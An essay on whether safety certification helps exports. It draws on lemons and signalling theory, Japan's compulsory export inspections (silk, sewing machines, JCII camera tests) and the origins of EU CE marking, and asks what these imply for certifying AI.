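# Safety Certification and Exports: Evidence from Japan's Export Inspections, CE Marking and ISO 9000, and What It Implies for AI

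## How a safety certificate can win foreign buyers, and how it can lose its meaning

Safety certification is a statement, by a body other than the seller, that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the bureau among the early American schemes, along with the wheat grades the Chicago Board of Trade introduced in 1848.

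Governments also used safety certification to help sell goods abroad. Japan made inspection compulsory for many of its exports. The European Union requires the CE mark on many products, and a maker who applies it declares that the product meets EU law. ISO 9000, a family of international standards for how an organisation manages quality, first appeared in 1987, and exporters in most countries now hold certificates to it. All three schemes have run long enough to test the belief that proof of safety helps a country export. Such a test has to distinguish whether exports rose, whether quality rose, and whether the certificate caused either, because exports can rise while quality stays the same, and both can rise for reasons unrelated to certificates.

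People now ask whether safety certificates can win foreign buyers for AI, because governments want to export it and few buyers can tell how safe it is. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the American AI export programme to get other countries to adopt American standards. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that the country with the first trusted checks on AI will command higher prices.

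### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

The theory starts with the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). An owner soon learns whether a car is sound or a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars on offer get worse.

In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so buyers refuse. At any lower price, the average quality on offer is still half the price, so the average car is worth only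 three quarters of the price to a buyer, and nothing sells.

Most real markets survive, and for exports the milder version of the problem matters more. When buyers judge sellers by their group's average quality, a seller who takes care raises that average only slightly and shares the benefit with the whole group, including its careless members. For foreign buyers, the group is often a country. Akerlof cited India, where according to a 1967 newspaper report some 85 per cent of exports were under some type of quality control, and he took the need for such controls as a sign of how much quality varied. He also thought that government intervention could in some cases leave everyone better off, which is the basic argument for export inspection.

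Akerlof lists other ways sellers can reassure buyers, such as guarantees, brand names, chains and licences, and Dranove and Jin explain where each falls short. A guarantee suits a television better than a hospital stay, because a patient can't easily tell whether the hospital caused a bad outcome. Experience is little use for things people buy once. A brand takes years and money to build, which puts new sellers at a disadvantage. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it. Safety is often like that, because the owner of a heater that has never caught fire can't easily tell whether it was safe or they were lucky.

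An outside tester can do better because it has more expertise and can rate rival products on one scale. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional wisdom that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. If that is right, outside testing helped win foreign buyers, though the tester was based in the buyers' country and worked for them.

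### The certificate as a signal

Many statements about quality fail to separate good sellers from bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a signal can do so, using job applicants in place of sellers and education in place of the certificate. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Spence argued that they can learn this from a degree only if getting one takes less money, time or misery for productive people than for unproductive people. If the burden is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the degree distinguishes nobody. A degree can work as a signal even if it teaches nothing.

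In an invented example, buyers pay 100 for goods they know to be safe and 60 for goods they know to be unsafe. When they can't tell, and half the goods are safe, they pay 80. A certificate costs a careful seller 15, because the factory needs few changes, and a careless seller 50, because it needs many. A careful seller who certifies keeps 85 of the 100 buyers pay. A careless seller who certified would keep only 50, less than the 60 from selling uncertified goods. So only careful sellers buy the certificate, and buyers can rely on it.

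Then a lax certifier opens, and a careless seller can get certified for 18. At first certified goods still sell for 100, so the careless seller keeps 82 instead of 60 and signs up, as do all the other careless sellers. Half the certified goods are now unsafe, and the price returns to 80. Every seller now pays for a certificate that buyers can't use to distinguish safe goods from unsafe ones. Any seller who stopped paying would earn less, because buyers assume uncertified goods are unsafe and offer only 60.

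| | Careful seller keeps | Careless seller keeps | Spent on certificates, per pair of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Strict certifier (costs 15 and 50) | 85 | 60 | 15 |
| Lax certifier (costs 15 and 18) | 65 | 62 | 33 |

Spence described the same trap in the job market. Employers can keep requiring a degree that conveys no information about applicants, and applicants can keep paying for it, because those without it earn less.

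A certificate can also lose its meaning gradually. If passing cost a careless seller 30, careless sellers would get certified only until the certified price fell to 90, which happens when a third of them hold the certificate. The number of certificates rises as their value falls, so a rising count is poor evidence that a scheme works.

Even the strict version of the scheme reduces what the careful and careless sellers keep between them, from 160 to 145. The careful seller gains 5 only because there are plenty of careless ones to stand apart from. If nine goods in ten were safe, buyers would pay 96 without any certificate, and a careful seller who had to certify would keep only 85. In Spence's example of a population split evenly between the two types, signalling can likewise leave everyone worse off. Once the requirement is hard enough to keep careless sellers out, making it harder adds cost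 without separating the two types any better.

So far in this example, certificates have only sorted sellers, without improving them. Quality rises only if a careless seller can become careful for less than the reward for doing so. Without certificates that reward is zero, since both types get 80. With the strict certifier it is 25, the difference between 85 and 60, and with the lax certifier it is 3.

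### Who writes, who certifies, who accredits

Several organisations are involved in a certificate, and buyers often mistake them for one. A standard-setter writes the requirements. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that auditors check firms against. ISO does not certify anyone, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Certifiers, often private companies, examine firms against the standard and issue the certificates. Accreditors check the certifiers.

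*International Standards and International Trade* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2012) describes an ISO 9000 system in which each country has one government-designed accrediting agency to vouch for the competence of the certifiers there, and firms seek certificates in their home country. The accreditors belong to the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which replaced two older associations, one for accreditors of certifiers and one for accreditors of laboratories.

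Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and according to ISO's guidance, one without accreditation may still be reputable. A foreign buyer may therefore have to check the certifier as well as the firm to know what a certificate is worth. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) states that a certificate does nothing for a firm's reputation when the certifier's competence is in doubt. It adds that research on ISO 9000 and trade had largely ignored the accreditation bodies that settle such doubts.

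Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the general name for any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements. Other forms include laboratory tests, regular inspection and, least demanding, the maker's own declaration. ISO's *Conformity assessment* also describes mutual recognition, in which countries formally accept the results of one another's testing, inspection or certification. This saves exporters from proving the same thing twice, but it exposes each country to the failings of the weakest certifier whose work it has agreed to accept.

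### Races to the bottom, and the opposite prediction

"Race to the bottom" has two meanings in this field, and they call for different evidence. In the first, governments can compete by loosening safety rules. Strict rules raise costs for a country's sellers, so a rival with looser rules can undersell them. The strict country then loosens its rules to keep its factories, and the rival loosens further. In the second, certifiers can compete for clients by being less strict. Firms have reason to prefer cheap, lenient certifiers, so strict ones lose clients. This pressure is stronger where the firms being certified pay the certifier.

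The lax certifier in the example changed no law. A country can keep strict rules while its certifiers approve goods with little checking, and a study that compared statutes would not detect the problem. Unlike a change in the law, which is public, lax checking comes to light only when somebody retests certified goods or the goods fail.

Trade may also raise standards. A large, rich market applies its rules to imports as well as local goods, so foreign makers must meet those rules to sell there. If their own government then adopts the same rules, makers who have already paid to meet them lose little and gain an edge over local rivals who haven't. Political scientists call this the California effect, because other states later adopted California's strict limits on car exhaust.

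Nguyen uses aviation to answer critics who fear that checks on AI would hand the market to rivals without any. American carriers opposed safety reporting requirements, and foreign carriers later adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners asked for them. Aviation favors his argument, because plane crashes are public and insurers can count them, which makes care unusually easy to reward.

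The invented market suggests that whether a government gains more from strict or loose rules depends on whether foreign buyers pay more for goods they can trust. If they pay 80 whatever a seller does, requiring nothing is cheapest. If they pay 100 for goods they can trust and 60 for the rest, strict rules pay for themselves as long as taking care and proving it together cost less than 40.

### Measuring the effect on trade

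Economists look for these effects mostly with the gravity model, which borrows its form from Newton. Two countries trade more the larger their economies are, and less the more it costs them to trade with each other. UNCTAD's *Partial equilibrium trade policy analysis with structural gravity* writes it as

$$X_{ij} = \frac{Y_i E_j}{Y}\left(\frac{t_{ij}}{\Pi_i P_j}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is what country $i$ exports to country $j$, $Y_i$ is the exporter's output, $E_j$ is the importer's spending and $Y$ is world output. The fraction in front gives trade without friction, in which a country that makes a tenth of the world's output would supply a tenth of what every country spends. The bracket adjusts that figure for friction. In it, $t_{ij}$ is the cost of trading between the two countries. The terms below $t_{ij}$ measure how easily the exporter reaches markets in general and how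 easily the rest of the world reaches the importer. Because $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers switch between countries' goods, is greater than 1, a higher trading cost means less trade. A certificate that foreign buyers trust lowers $t_{ij}$, while one that they demand and the exporter can barely afford raises it.

Studies usually report their results as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another. The best-studied one relates trade to distance. Disdier and Head (2006), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade*, collected 1,467 estimates from 103 papers and found a mean of about 0.9, so 10 per cent more distance goes with about 9 per cent less trade. The estimates varied widely, with nine in ten between 0.28 and 1.55.

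Disdier and Head cite a calculation that the effect of distance on trade is roughly ten times too large for shipping costs to explain, and its author's guess that unfamiliarity accounts for the rest. They also cite an estimated distance effect of 1.1 for digital goods consumed over the internet, which need no shipping. If unfamiliarity is itself a barrier to trade, a certificate might lower it. That is still a conjecture, and it is harder to test than it looks.

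If countries with more certificates export more, that is only weak evidence that certificates increase exports. A firm that wins a German customer may get certified because the customer asks for it, in which case the export caused the certificate. Clougherty and Grajek list meeting buyers' requirements as one of the three main motives for ISO 9000 certification, along with government rules and internal efficiency. They also cite work that found causation running both ways between standards and trade, using Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another. A third factor can also affect both certification and exports. For example, where public institutions work well, certificates are cheaper to get and exporting is probably easier.

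UNCTAD calls the first problem reverse causality and gives the example of trade agreements, which countries tend to sign with partners they already trade with. One remedy is to follow the same pair of countries over time, which removes the effect of anything fixed about the pair, such as distance, language or long habit. Another is to find an instrument, something that changes certification and affects trade only through that change, but reliable instruments are scarce.

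The effect of a scheme that covers all of a country's exports is hard to measure. The recommended method adjusts separately for each exporting country in each year, and that adjustment absorbs the effect of anything the country does to all its exports at once, including a compulsory inspection law. UNCTAD describes how to get around this by adding each country's domestic sales to the data and comparing them with its exports, since a law on exports does not apply to domestic sales.

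### Five conditions for a certificate to pay

Theory and the small studies around it give five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Buyers cannot judge quality themselves. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, model a market in which some buyers are better informed than others, and there some of the best sellers skip the signal and deal with the experts. Track records matter as well. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay's "top rated seller" badge in Britain did more for sellers with short histories, and more in categories where few others held it.

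2. Earning the certificate takes real change from a careless seller. This is the gap between 15 and 50, and it has to come from care rather than from size or wealth. Clougherty and Grajek cite an estimate of $50,000 to $250,000 for putting ISO 9000 in place, which a small careful firm may find harder to pay than a large careless one. Good firms that go without then suffer for it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and so can push some good makers out, and that welfare can fall even when certificates are free, if they are inaccurate enough.

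3. The destination recognises it. The price of 100 exists only where buyers, and officials at the border, accept the certificate. If the foreign market insists on a second one at the same cost, the careful seller keeps 70, less than the 80 on offer when nobody certified.

4. The certifier loses by passing bad goods. The loss can come through reputation, through the courts, or through an accreditor who withdraws approval. Dranove and Jin discuss stock analysts who rate shares that their own employers are selling, and suggest that the practice can last if the analyst has a personal name to protect.

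5. The test predicts performance in use. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, set out the difficulty with another eBay case. In 2016 the site dropped most buyers' reports from the criteria for its badge and added direct measures of what sellers do. Results are closer to what buyers care about, but luck enters into them, and a seller who can lose the badge through bad luck may stop trying. Measures of effort are fairer to the seller and may miss what matters. In Spence's model the market corrects a bad test, because employers see how their hires turn out and revise what they will pay for a degree. When harm is rare, slow or hard to trace to the product, buyers get no such correction, and they can go on paying 100 for a certificate that was never worth it.

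## Japan inspects its exports, 1895 to 1997

On and off for about a century, Japanese law barred certain goods from export until they had been inspected. The first was raw silk, in 1895. The last of these laws, the Export Inspection Law, dates from 1957 and ended in 1997. Over that century, Japanese goods, which buyers in richer countries had thought cheap and inferior, gained a reputation for quality, and Japan exported them in enormous numbers. Few countries offer a more encouraging example to a government that hopes to win customers by proving its goods are sound, though it is far less certain how much of the change came from the inspections.

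### Silk, matches and soap

Raw silk absorbs water from the air, and merchants sell it by weight, so a buyer can end up paying silk prices for water. A conditioning house deals with this by drying a sample from each bale and calculating the bale's weight at a standard moisture level. Japan's Raw Silk Conditioning Houses Law, in force from 1895 to 1911, gave these houses a legal basis. Few goods suit certification better than silk, because buyers can't see the excess water, an inspector can measure it with an oven and scales, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

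During the First World War boom, foreign buyers were so short of goods that they could not turn shipments away, and Japanese exporters sent them matches that did not light, pencils that left no mark and soap that did not clean. As complaints mounted, officials extended inspection to many more goods. But Japan had no expert inspectors, and the people who did the work did it badly. Exporters soon learned the lowest quality that would pass and aimed for it. Buyers complained but ordered again at higher prices.

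Inspections and export earnings both rose in those years, while quality fell towards the minimum that inspectors would accept. Where buyers pay the same for anything that passes inspection, a maker whose goods exceed the minimum standard has a reason to lower their quality to it.

### From the seller's word to an outside inspector

In 1948 the government replaced four narrower laws with the Law concerning Control of Export Commodities. The earlier laws covered silk fabrics (1927), marine products (1934), a group of staple exports (1936) and woollens (1940), and private bodies had carried out the inspections under them. The government argued that private inspection went against the spirit of Japan's antimonopoly law and that state inspectors would be stricter and fairer. The new law's stated aim was to "enhance good reputation and improve quality" of exports.

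Ministers could set grades for any export whose quality was hard to distinguish, and the exporter then had to label the goods with the right grade. For a fixed list of goods, ministers also had to set minimum standards of health, sanitation, safety and purity. The list covered tea, canned and processed food, medicines, laboratory reagents, matches, light bulbs, and optical instruments such as binoculars and microscopes. Goods below the minimum could not be exported. State inspectors could check grades and minimum standards when they thought it necessary, but for most goods the scheme relied on the maker or exporter to grade the goods and declare the result.

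Exporters whose goods failed inspection still had ways to sell them. An exporter whose goods carried too high a grade had to correct the label. If the buyer then refused the goods and nobody else bought them for export within 90 days, the minister had to tell a government agency to buy them at an official price, provided that the maker had used materials allocated under rationing. Goods that fell below a minimum standard were treated the same way. If the agency had not bought the goods within 30 days, the owner could sell them through ordinary trade channels, which for goods unfit for export meant the home market. Deterrence came from criminal penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30,000 yen, about $83 at the exchange rate set the following spring.

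The government amended the scheme twice in its first three years. The first amending law (1949) followed the devaluation of the pound, which had increased competition in export markets. It let ministers set minimum standards wherever they saw a need, allowed producers as well as exporters to take responsibility for inspection, and provided for on-the-spot checks. The second amending law (1951) was a bigger change, ending reliance on the seller's own word after about two and a half years. Ministers told parliament that criticism from abroad was growing, that much of it concerned inspection, and that many buyers were receiving goods that did not match their orders.

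From 1951, goods that took special equipment and knowledge to judge could leave Japan only if they carried a mark from a government office or a registered inspection body, the date and the inspector's name. A registered body had to use the machines and qualified staff that the minister prescribed, keep books that officials could examine, and promptly serve anyone who asked. Registration lasted two years. The minister could cancel it if the body broke the law, and the body then had to wait a year before reapplying. An inspector who did not use the prescribed equipment could face a year in prison. The law barred ordinary trade associations from registering unless they had an exemption from the act that governed them. Government offices could charge no more than one per cent of the value of the goods.

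The 1951 version also made the consequences of failure harsher. The state no longer bought rejected goods. Officials marked them instead, and the exporter could ship them only after a fresh inspection and the minister's confirmation. The maximum fine rose tenfold, to 300,000 yen. Ministers could also formally warn an exporter whose goods fell short of the contract and harmed Japan's trade.

All this predated the Export Inspection Law, which took effect on 1 February 1958 under a cabinet order on its starting date (1957). A separate cabinet order, the Order on Export Inspection Items (1957), listed the goods the law covered, so the government could add or drop a good without going back to parliament. One of its four schedules paired goods with the materials that went into them. The Export Inspection Law Enforcement Order (1957) put the trade ministry in charge jointly with whichever ministry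 was responsible for the product, and let the ministries demand reports from the people involved.

The government made its last designations under the old law on 2 November 1957, when it designated plywood, veneer chests, apples, pears, chestnuts, vegetables and bulbs, according to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry's amended fee order (1957). Sixty days later, from 1 January 1958, exporters could not ship any of these goods without an inspection. The agriculture ministry's inspection office checked the fruit, vegetables and bulbs. Exporters could take plywood and veneer chests either to that office or to a private foundation, the Japan Plywood Inspection Association. Sewing machines had their own inspection body, the Japan Sewing Machinery Inspection Association.

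### What an inspector did to a camera

The Japan Camera Industry Institute (JCII), a foundation established in 1954, inspected cameras. Its job was to repair the damage done by some Japanese makers, most of them small, that had sold poor equipment abroad. Camera collectors still recognize its oval "PASSED" sticker. *What Does the "JCII Passed" Label Mean on Japanese Super-8 Cameras?* (2023), a blog post by a collector who has visited the institute's museum, describes the tests. A hobbyist's blog is a weak source for an official procedure, but its figures are very specific.

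At least twice a year an inspector picked three units of a product at random for what the institute called a type test. Technicians measured whether the lens, viewfinder and exposure meter performed as stated. They left a film camera for two hours at −5 °C, then filmed a resolution chart and a metronome to see whether the lens had shifted or the motor had slowed, and did the same at 40 °C. They dropped the packed camera on all six sides with a force of 70 g, seventy times its weight, and shook it for twenty minutes along each of three axes. The force was based on readings from accelerometers packed inside real shipments to the West, which had recorded shocks of up to 110 g.

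Products that passed went on to lot inspection. For a shipment of 300 cameras, for example, an inspector used a sampling table to draw 40 and checked 16 properties, including light leaks, sharpness and running speed. The exporter got the customs papers and the stickers only after this inspection.

Sampling of this kind puts pressure on a maker even though inspectors check fewer than one camera in seven. Suppose that one faulty camera among the 40 was enough to fail the lot, though the real table may have allowed some faults. A lot with 30 faulty cameras among its 300 would pass about one time in a hundred, a lot with 15 about one time in nine, and a lot with only 3 about two times in three. Even a maker with one bad camera in a hundred would therefore have about a third of its lots rejected, and would have good reason to lower its fault rate further. But a lot that passed could still contain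 some bad cameras, so the sticker did not guarantee that any particular camera was free of faults.

Another collector's page, *Reflections on the JCII PASSED oval stickers*, also says that the sticker certified the model, which could not be a blatant copy of a German one. It adds that makers outside the scheme used their own stickers that read only "PASSED". If that is right, border enforcement was incomplete. It also suggests that shopkeepers or customers valued the real sticker, since makers would otherwise have had no reason to imitate it.

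### More machines first, better machines later

The best evidence on quality comes from sewing machines. Takeuchi (2003), in *Quality Improvement of Japanese Sewing Machine and Export Inspection Law*, measured it by the results of Japan's own export inspections and by the ratings of Consumers Union, the American publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Buyers at first dismissed the Japanese machines as "cheap and nasty" imitations of Singer, the American make. According to Takeuchi's figures, they had overtaken Singer in both quantity and quality by 1969. He also gives dates for cameras, where the rivals were German makers.

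| | Sewing machines | Cameras | Watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the rival in quantity produced | 1957 | 1962 | – |
| Passed the rival in quality | 1969 | 1976 | – |
| Released from compulsory inspection | 1974 | 1989 | 1991 |

Each measure can be used to check the other. Rejections may fall because machines are better, inspectors are more lenient or makers have learned to pass the test, so inspection results alone are suspect. Consumers Union worked for American shoppers and had no stake in Japan's reputation, but its ratings compare products on sale at the same time, so a Japanese maker could overtake a rival that had stopped improving. The collector who wrote about the stickers thinks this was true of German camera makers, who were convinced that their cameras could not be bettered and kept making the designs that had sold so well in the 1950s.

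Japan achieved quantity twelve years before quality in sewing machines, and fourteen years before in cameras. It was outproducing Singer while Singer's machines were still better, so it can't have first won customers through better quality. Lower prices are the obvious possible explanation. Inspection may still have helped, even if no Japanese machine was as good as Singer's, by making a cheap machine an acceptable risk. A buyer who expects one cheap machine in five to be useless will pay more for a Singer, but may stop doing so once inspection keeps the useless ones from being exported.

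For the same reason, inspection is a poor explanation of what happened later. A machine can meet a minimum standard without being better than a Singer. Unless the inspectors kept raising the minimum until it exceeded the quality of the best American machines, the makers made the final improvements for other reasons. The Export Inspection Law also took effect in February 1958, too late to explain the overtaking of 1957. If inspection contributed by then, it was through the controls of 1948 and 1951.

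Japan did not promptly release successful products from inspection either. Sewing machines stayed under inspection for five years after they had surpassed Singer's in quality, and cameras for thirteen years after they had surpassed German ones. Takeuchi describes the goal as both improving quality and keeping it stable, and stability takes time to demonstrate. Still, thirteen years is a long time to spend demonstrating it. An inspection body that collects fees has little reason to end inspections, and makers may have found the sticker worth a fee that was small relative to the price of a camera. The dates are consistent with any of these explanations.

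### What else made Japanese goods better

In 1949 the sewing machine industry and the government agreed on standards for household machines and their parts, which became the norm across the industry during the 1950s. With standard parts, an assembler can buy a shuttle or a bobbin case from any of several suppliers and know that it will fit. Suppliers then compete on price and accuracy, and a bad batch fails a gauge check long before it reaches a customer. Camera and watch makers had no such standards.

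Takeuchi names the standard parts as one reason why sewing machines became competitive earlier than cameras and watches. This comparison is evidence against inspection as the main cause. All three industries were under compulsory inspection, so inspection alone can't explain why sewing machines reached the top seven years before cameras and left the scheme fifteen years before them. Three industries are very few, and they differ in other ways. Singer may have been easier to catch than the German camera makers, for example. But the parts standard did vary between the industries, so it could explain the difference. It also worked without a certificate, since Americans who bought the finished machines didn't need to know that the standard existed.

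Quality control inside the factories also changed from 1950, when Japanese engineers took up statistical methods, many of them learned from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. These methods catch a drifting machine tool before it spoils a day's output, whereas inspection at the docks finds faults only after the goods are made. The two can work together, because a maker whose lots are rejected at the docks has a reason to adopt statistical methods. Canon applied manufacturing experience from the wartime arms industry to cameras with interchangeable parts. For sewing machines, Takeuchi gives the credit primarily to the makers' persistent efforts and to export promotion policy, in which he includes the Export Inspection Law.

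### What else sold them

More factors besides inspection could have affected sales, and several of them were very strong. *The Japanese System of Foreign Exchange and Trade Control, 1950-1964* (Takagi, 1996) dates the start of the unified exchange rate system to 25 April 1949, when Japan fixed the yen at 360 to the dollar. The rate held until 1971, which let Japanese factories pass much of their productivity gains to foreign customers as lower prices.

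The government also rewarded exporters directly. From July 1949 they could use 3, 6 or 10 per cent of their foreign earnings, depending on what they sold, to import scarce goods. In 1952 the government raised the shares to 5, 10 and 15 per cent for sales to the dollar area and ended them for most other markets. Another scheme gave exporters of raw silk, whale oil and industrial plant licences to import Cuban sugar, which sold in Japan for far more than it cost. In May 1954 officials suspended the scheme for silk because exports had overshot their quarterly target. Japan had inspected raw silk exports since 1895, but the sugar licences seem to have pushed them past the target.

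Plywood exporters also had such an incentive. By November 1954 the government was allocating foreign exchange for importing lumber according to how much plywood a maker exported. Inspection became compulsory for plywood in January 1958. A researcher who looked only at inspection would overlook the government's other efforts to increase plywood exports, which had begun some years earlier.

Exports were growing fast well before the 1957 law. They rose from about $100 million in 1946 to $2.5 billion in 1956, according to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, a survey from the late 1950s. Between 1953 and 1956 they grew by 95 per cent, while world exports grew by 24 per cent and West Germany's by 67 per cent. *Japan's Postwar Economy* lists six possible causes of the boom of 1954 to 1956 without ranking them, and only one involves the quality of the goods. The six are falling prices at home, the export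 incentives, growing world demand, looser restrictions in countries that used sterling, better goods from more efficient factories, and traders' new freedom to trade.

Much of the growth was also in goods whose buyers had little use for an inspection sticker. Metal products and machinery made up half the increase in exports in 1956, and ships accounted for 70 per cent of that half, or about a third of the year's growth. Shipowners could send a surveyor to the yard instead of relying on a sticker. Most of the ships went to companies that registered them in Liberia, which did not judge Japanese ships by the quality of Japanese matches.

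Japanese cameras also had an unusual start, with a large market before any of the post-war laws existed. Nikon estimates in its company history that demand around 1946 was 170,000 cameras, mostly from official orders and from cameras that Japan planned to hold as collateral for imports such as food.

Industrial policy is the most commonly cited rival explanation, and it has been tested more carefully than inspection. *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2015) follows 227 manufacturing industries from 1960 to 1969, while the government removed import quotas from one product after another and raised some tariffs to compensate. In simple estimates, both tariff protection and the end of quotas seemed to raise value added and output per worker. Those gains disappeared once the estimates controlled for shocks common to all industries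 and for each industry's own trend. Losing a quota still cut an industry's output and employment, and tariffs helped to maintain both, but neither made industries more productive. This weakens the case for protection as the source of Japan's rising quality, though the study measures productivity rather than quality and does not cover the 1950s or export incentives.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

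The same method would suit export inspection. Inspection reached different goods at different times and left them at different times, just as the removal of quotas did. One could estimate

$$\ln Q_{it} = a_i + b_t + \lambda D_{it} + g_i t + e_{it}$$

where $Q_{it}$ is the quality of good $i$ in year $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 in the years when the good was under compulsory inspection and 0 otherwise. The term $a_i$ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a good, and $b_t$ whatever hits every good in the same year, such as a change in the exchange rate. The term $g_i t$ gives each good its own steady trend. What is left over for $\lambda$ is the change in quality that goes with inspection, and $e_{it}$ is error. Everything depends on the trends. Japanese cameras were getting better anyway, and without $g_i t$ the estimate would hand the whole improvement to the inspectors, which is the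 mistake that Kiyota and Okazaki found in the simple estimates of industrial policy.

Nobody seems to have done this for export inspection. It would take four things.

- Similar goods that were never under inspection, in the same years.
- A measure of quality from outside the scheme. Consumers Union's ratings would do for goods that Americans bought.
- The dates on which each good entered and left the scheme, which official orders recorded.
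- Some way of dealing with how officials chose the goods.

The choice of goods is the hardest of these. Ministers acted on complaints from abroad, so a good tended to come under inspection when its quality was at its worst. Quality usually improves from such a low point even without inspection, so a study that tracked these goods would wrongly credit inspection with the improvement. Officials also released a good from inspection once its quality was high and steady, so a study that compared inspected goods with released ones would make inspection look harmful.

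Comparing cameras sold in Japan with cameras sold abroad, much as UNCTAD does with trade figures, would partly solve this problem. Models sold only in Japan faced no JCII test but came from the same factories in the same years. The institute's museum keeps a sample of every camera and projector model made in Japan, including a few that the visiting collector did not recognise and took to be models for the home market. If home-market cameras improved as fast as exported ones, that would suggest that the factories, rather than the inspections, were responsible, though not conclusively, because a maker who tightened up a production line to satisfy the inspectors would also improve the cameras it sold at home.

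Comparing whole countries is easier but less informative. In May 1947 a British MP asked what inspections the Board of Trade carried out on exports, and the minister answered "None, Sir," according to Hansard (1947), the record of Parliament. The MP told him that foreign buyers were worried about the poor quality of some British goods, but he thought such a system impracticable. Britain was therefore a large exporter with similar complaints and no inspectors. But Britain and Japan in 1947 also differed in wages, currencies and war damage, and with only two countries, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of inspection from those differences.

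### Why 1958 was not 1918

Inspections during the First World War boom did little for quality, while those of the 1950s at least coincided with a great improvement. The five conditions for a certificate to be worthwhile help show what had changed. One change was in buyers' alternatives. During the boom they took whatever Japan sent, but in the 1950s an American could buy a Singer sewing machine or a German camera instead, so a maker of bad goods lost the sale. Buyers still could not judge an unfamiliar Japanese machine in the shop, and they still lumped Japanese makers together.

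Compulsory inspection suits that situation and few others. Every exported camera had to pass, so the sticker could not help a buyer choose between Japanese cameras. But inspection could keep the worst goods at home and raise the average quality by which foreigners judged them all. The inspectors were also better placed, with prescribed equipment, tests based on what happens to a parcel at sea, and a registration they could lose. However, bodies close to the industry did some of the inspecting, and exporters paid the fees.

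Recognition abroad is the condition with the least evidence. Japanese customs officers enforced the scheme, but foreign customers were free to ignore it. The government evidently thought that foreigners should know about it, because its trade ministry compiled a guide in English, *The Inspection system of Japan's exports and law governing her exports* (1956). It is not known whether anyone paid more for a camera because of the oval sticker, though the imitation stickers are weak evidence that some did.

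Once people abroad knew Nikon and Canon by name, they no longer needed to judge a camera by its country, so the inspection sticker mattered little. Japanese goods had improved enough to make the law unnecessary, and it also ran against the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s. Japan repealed it in 1997, and in December of that year the government's Administrative Reform Council called for what *Establishment of the Ministry on Economy, Trade and Industry (METI)* quotes as "a freer and fairer society". Cameras had already left the scheme in 1989 and sewing machines in 1974.

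## Europe makes one mark open a whole market: CE marking since 1985

From 1948 to 1951 Japan let most exporters grade and declare their own goods, but it stopped after foreign buyers kept complaining. The European Union has relied on manufacturers' own declarations for many products for decades. A firm can put the CE mark on a kettle without anyone's permission and then sell it in every member state. The rules are the same for a kettle from Shenzhen and one from Stuttgart, so CE marking doesn't directly make European goods more attractive abroad. It is still relevant to whether proof of safety sells goods, because it shows what sellers gain when a large, rich market settles on a single form of proof.

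### From a French liqueur to the New Approach

In the 1970s a German importer, Rewe, wanted to sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 per cent. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep the drink out. Under the ruling, a member state could block a product lawfully sold in another member state only to protect something essential, such as health.

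The ruling promised mutual recognition, under which goods that met France's rules could also be sold in Germany. But it did little for goods that can hurt people. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) explains that the European treaty still let countries restrict imports on health and safety grounds, so a country with strict rules could refuse goods made under looser ones. The other way to open the market was to agree on common rules. Under what officials now call the Old Approach, lawmakers wrote detailed technical requirements into legislation and had to amend it whenever the technology changed.

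In 1985 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a New Approach. The Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) traces the idea to the liqueur case. If essential protections were the only valid reason to block a product, the law needed to cover only those protections. Each New Approach law therefore sets "essential requirements" for a class of products and leaves the detail to European standards bodies, where industry experts do most of the drafting.

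CENELEC writes the standards for electrical goods. The Low Voltage Directive requires adequate protection against injury for people and animals near electrical equipment, and CENELEC's standards turn this requirement into limits that a laboratory can test against. EU countries must adopt those standards and withdraw any national ones that conflict with them.

A maker that follows an EU harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume that the product is lawful unless they can show otherwise. A maker may use a different technical solution, but it then has to prove that the product meets the essential requirements. *Product Standards Harmonization and Firm Heterogeneity in International Trade* (Reyes, 2010) reports anecdotal evidence that this proof costs so much that exporters follow the standards instead, which makes these legally voluntary standards close to compulsory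 in practice.

### Who checks what, from module A to module H

In 1990, EU governments agreed on a menu of procedures, called modules, for showing that a product meets the rules. The 2008 New Legislative Framework kept the menu and replaced varied earlier rules with one template for product laws. Notified bodies do the outside checks. These are testing and certification organisations, often private, that member states appoint.

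| Module | What the maker does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Designs, tests and documents the product, then declares conformity | Nothing |
| B | Submits the design, usually with a specimen | Examines both and certifies the type |
| C | Makes products that match the certified type | Nothing, though variants add product checks |
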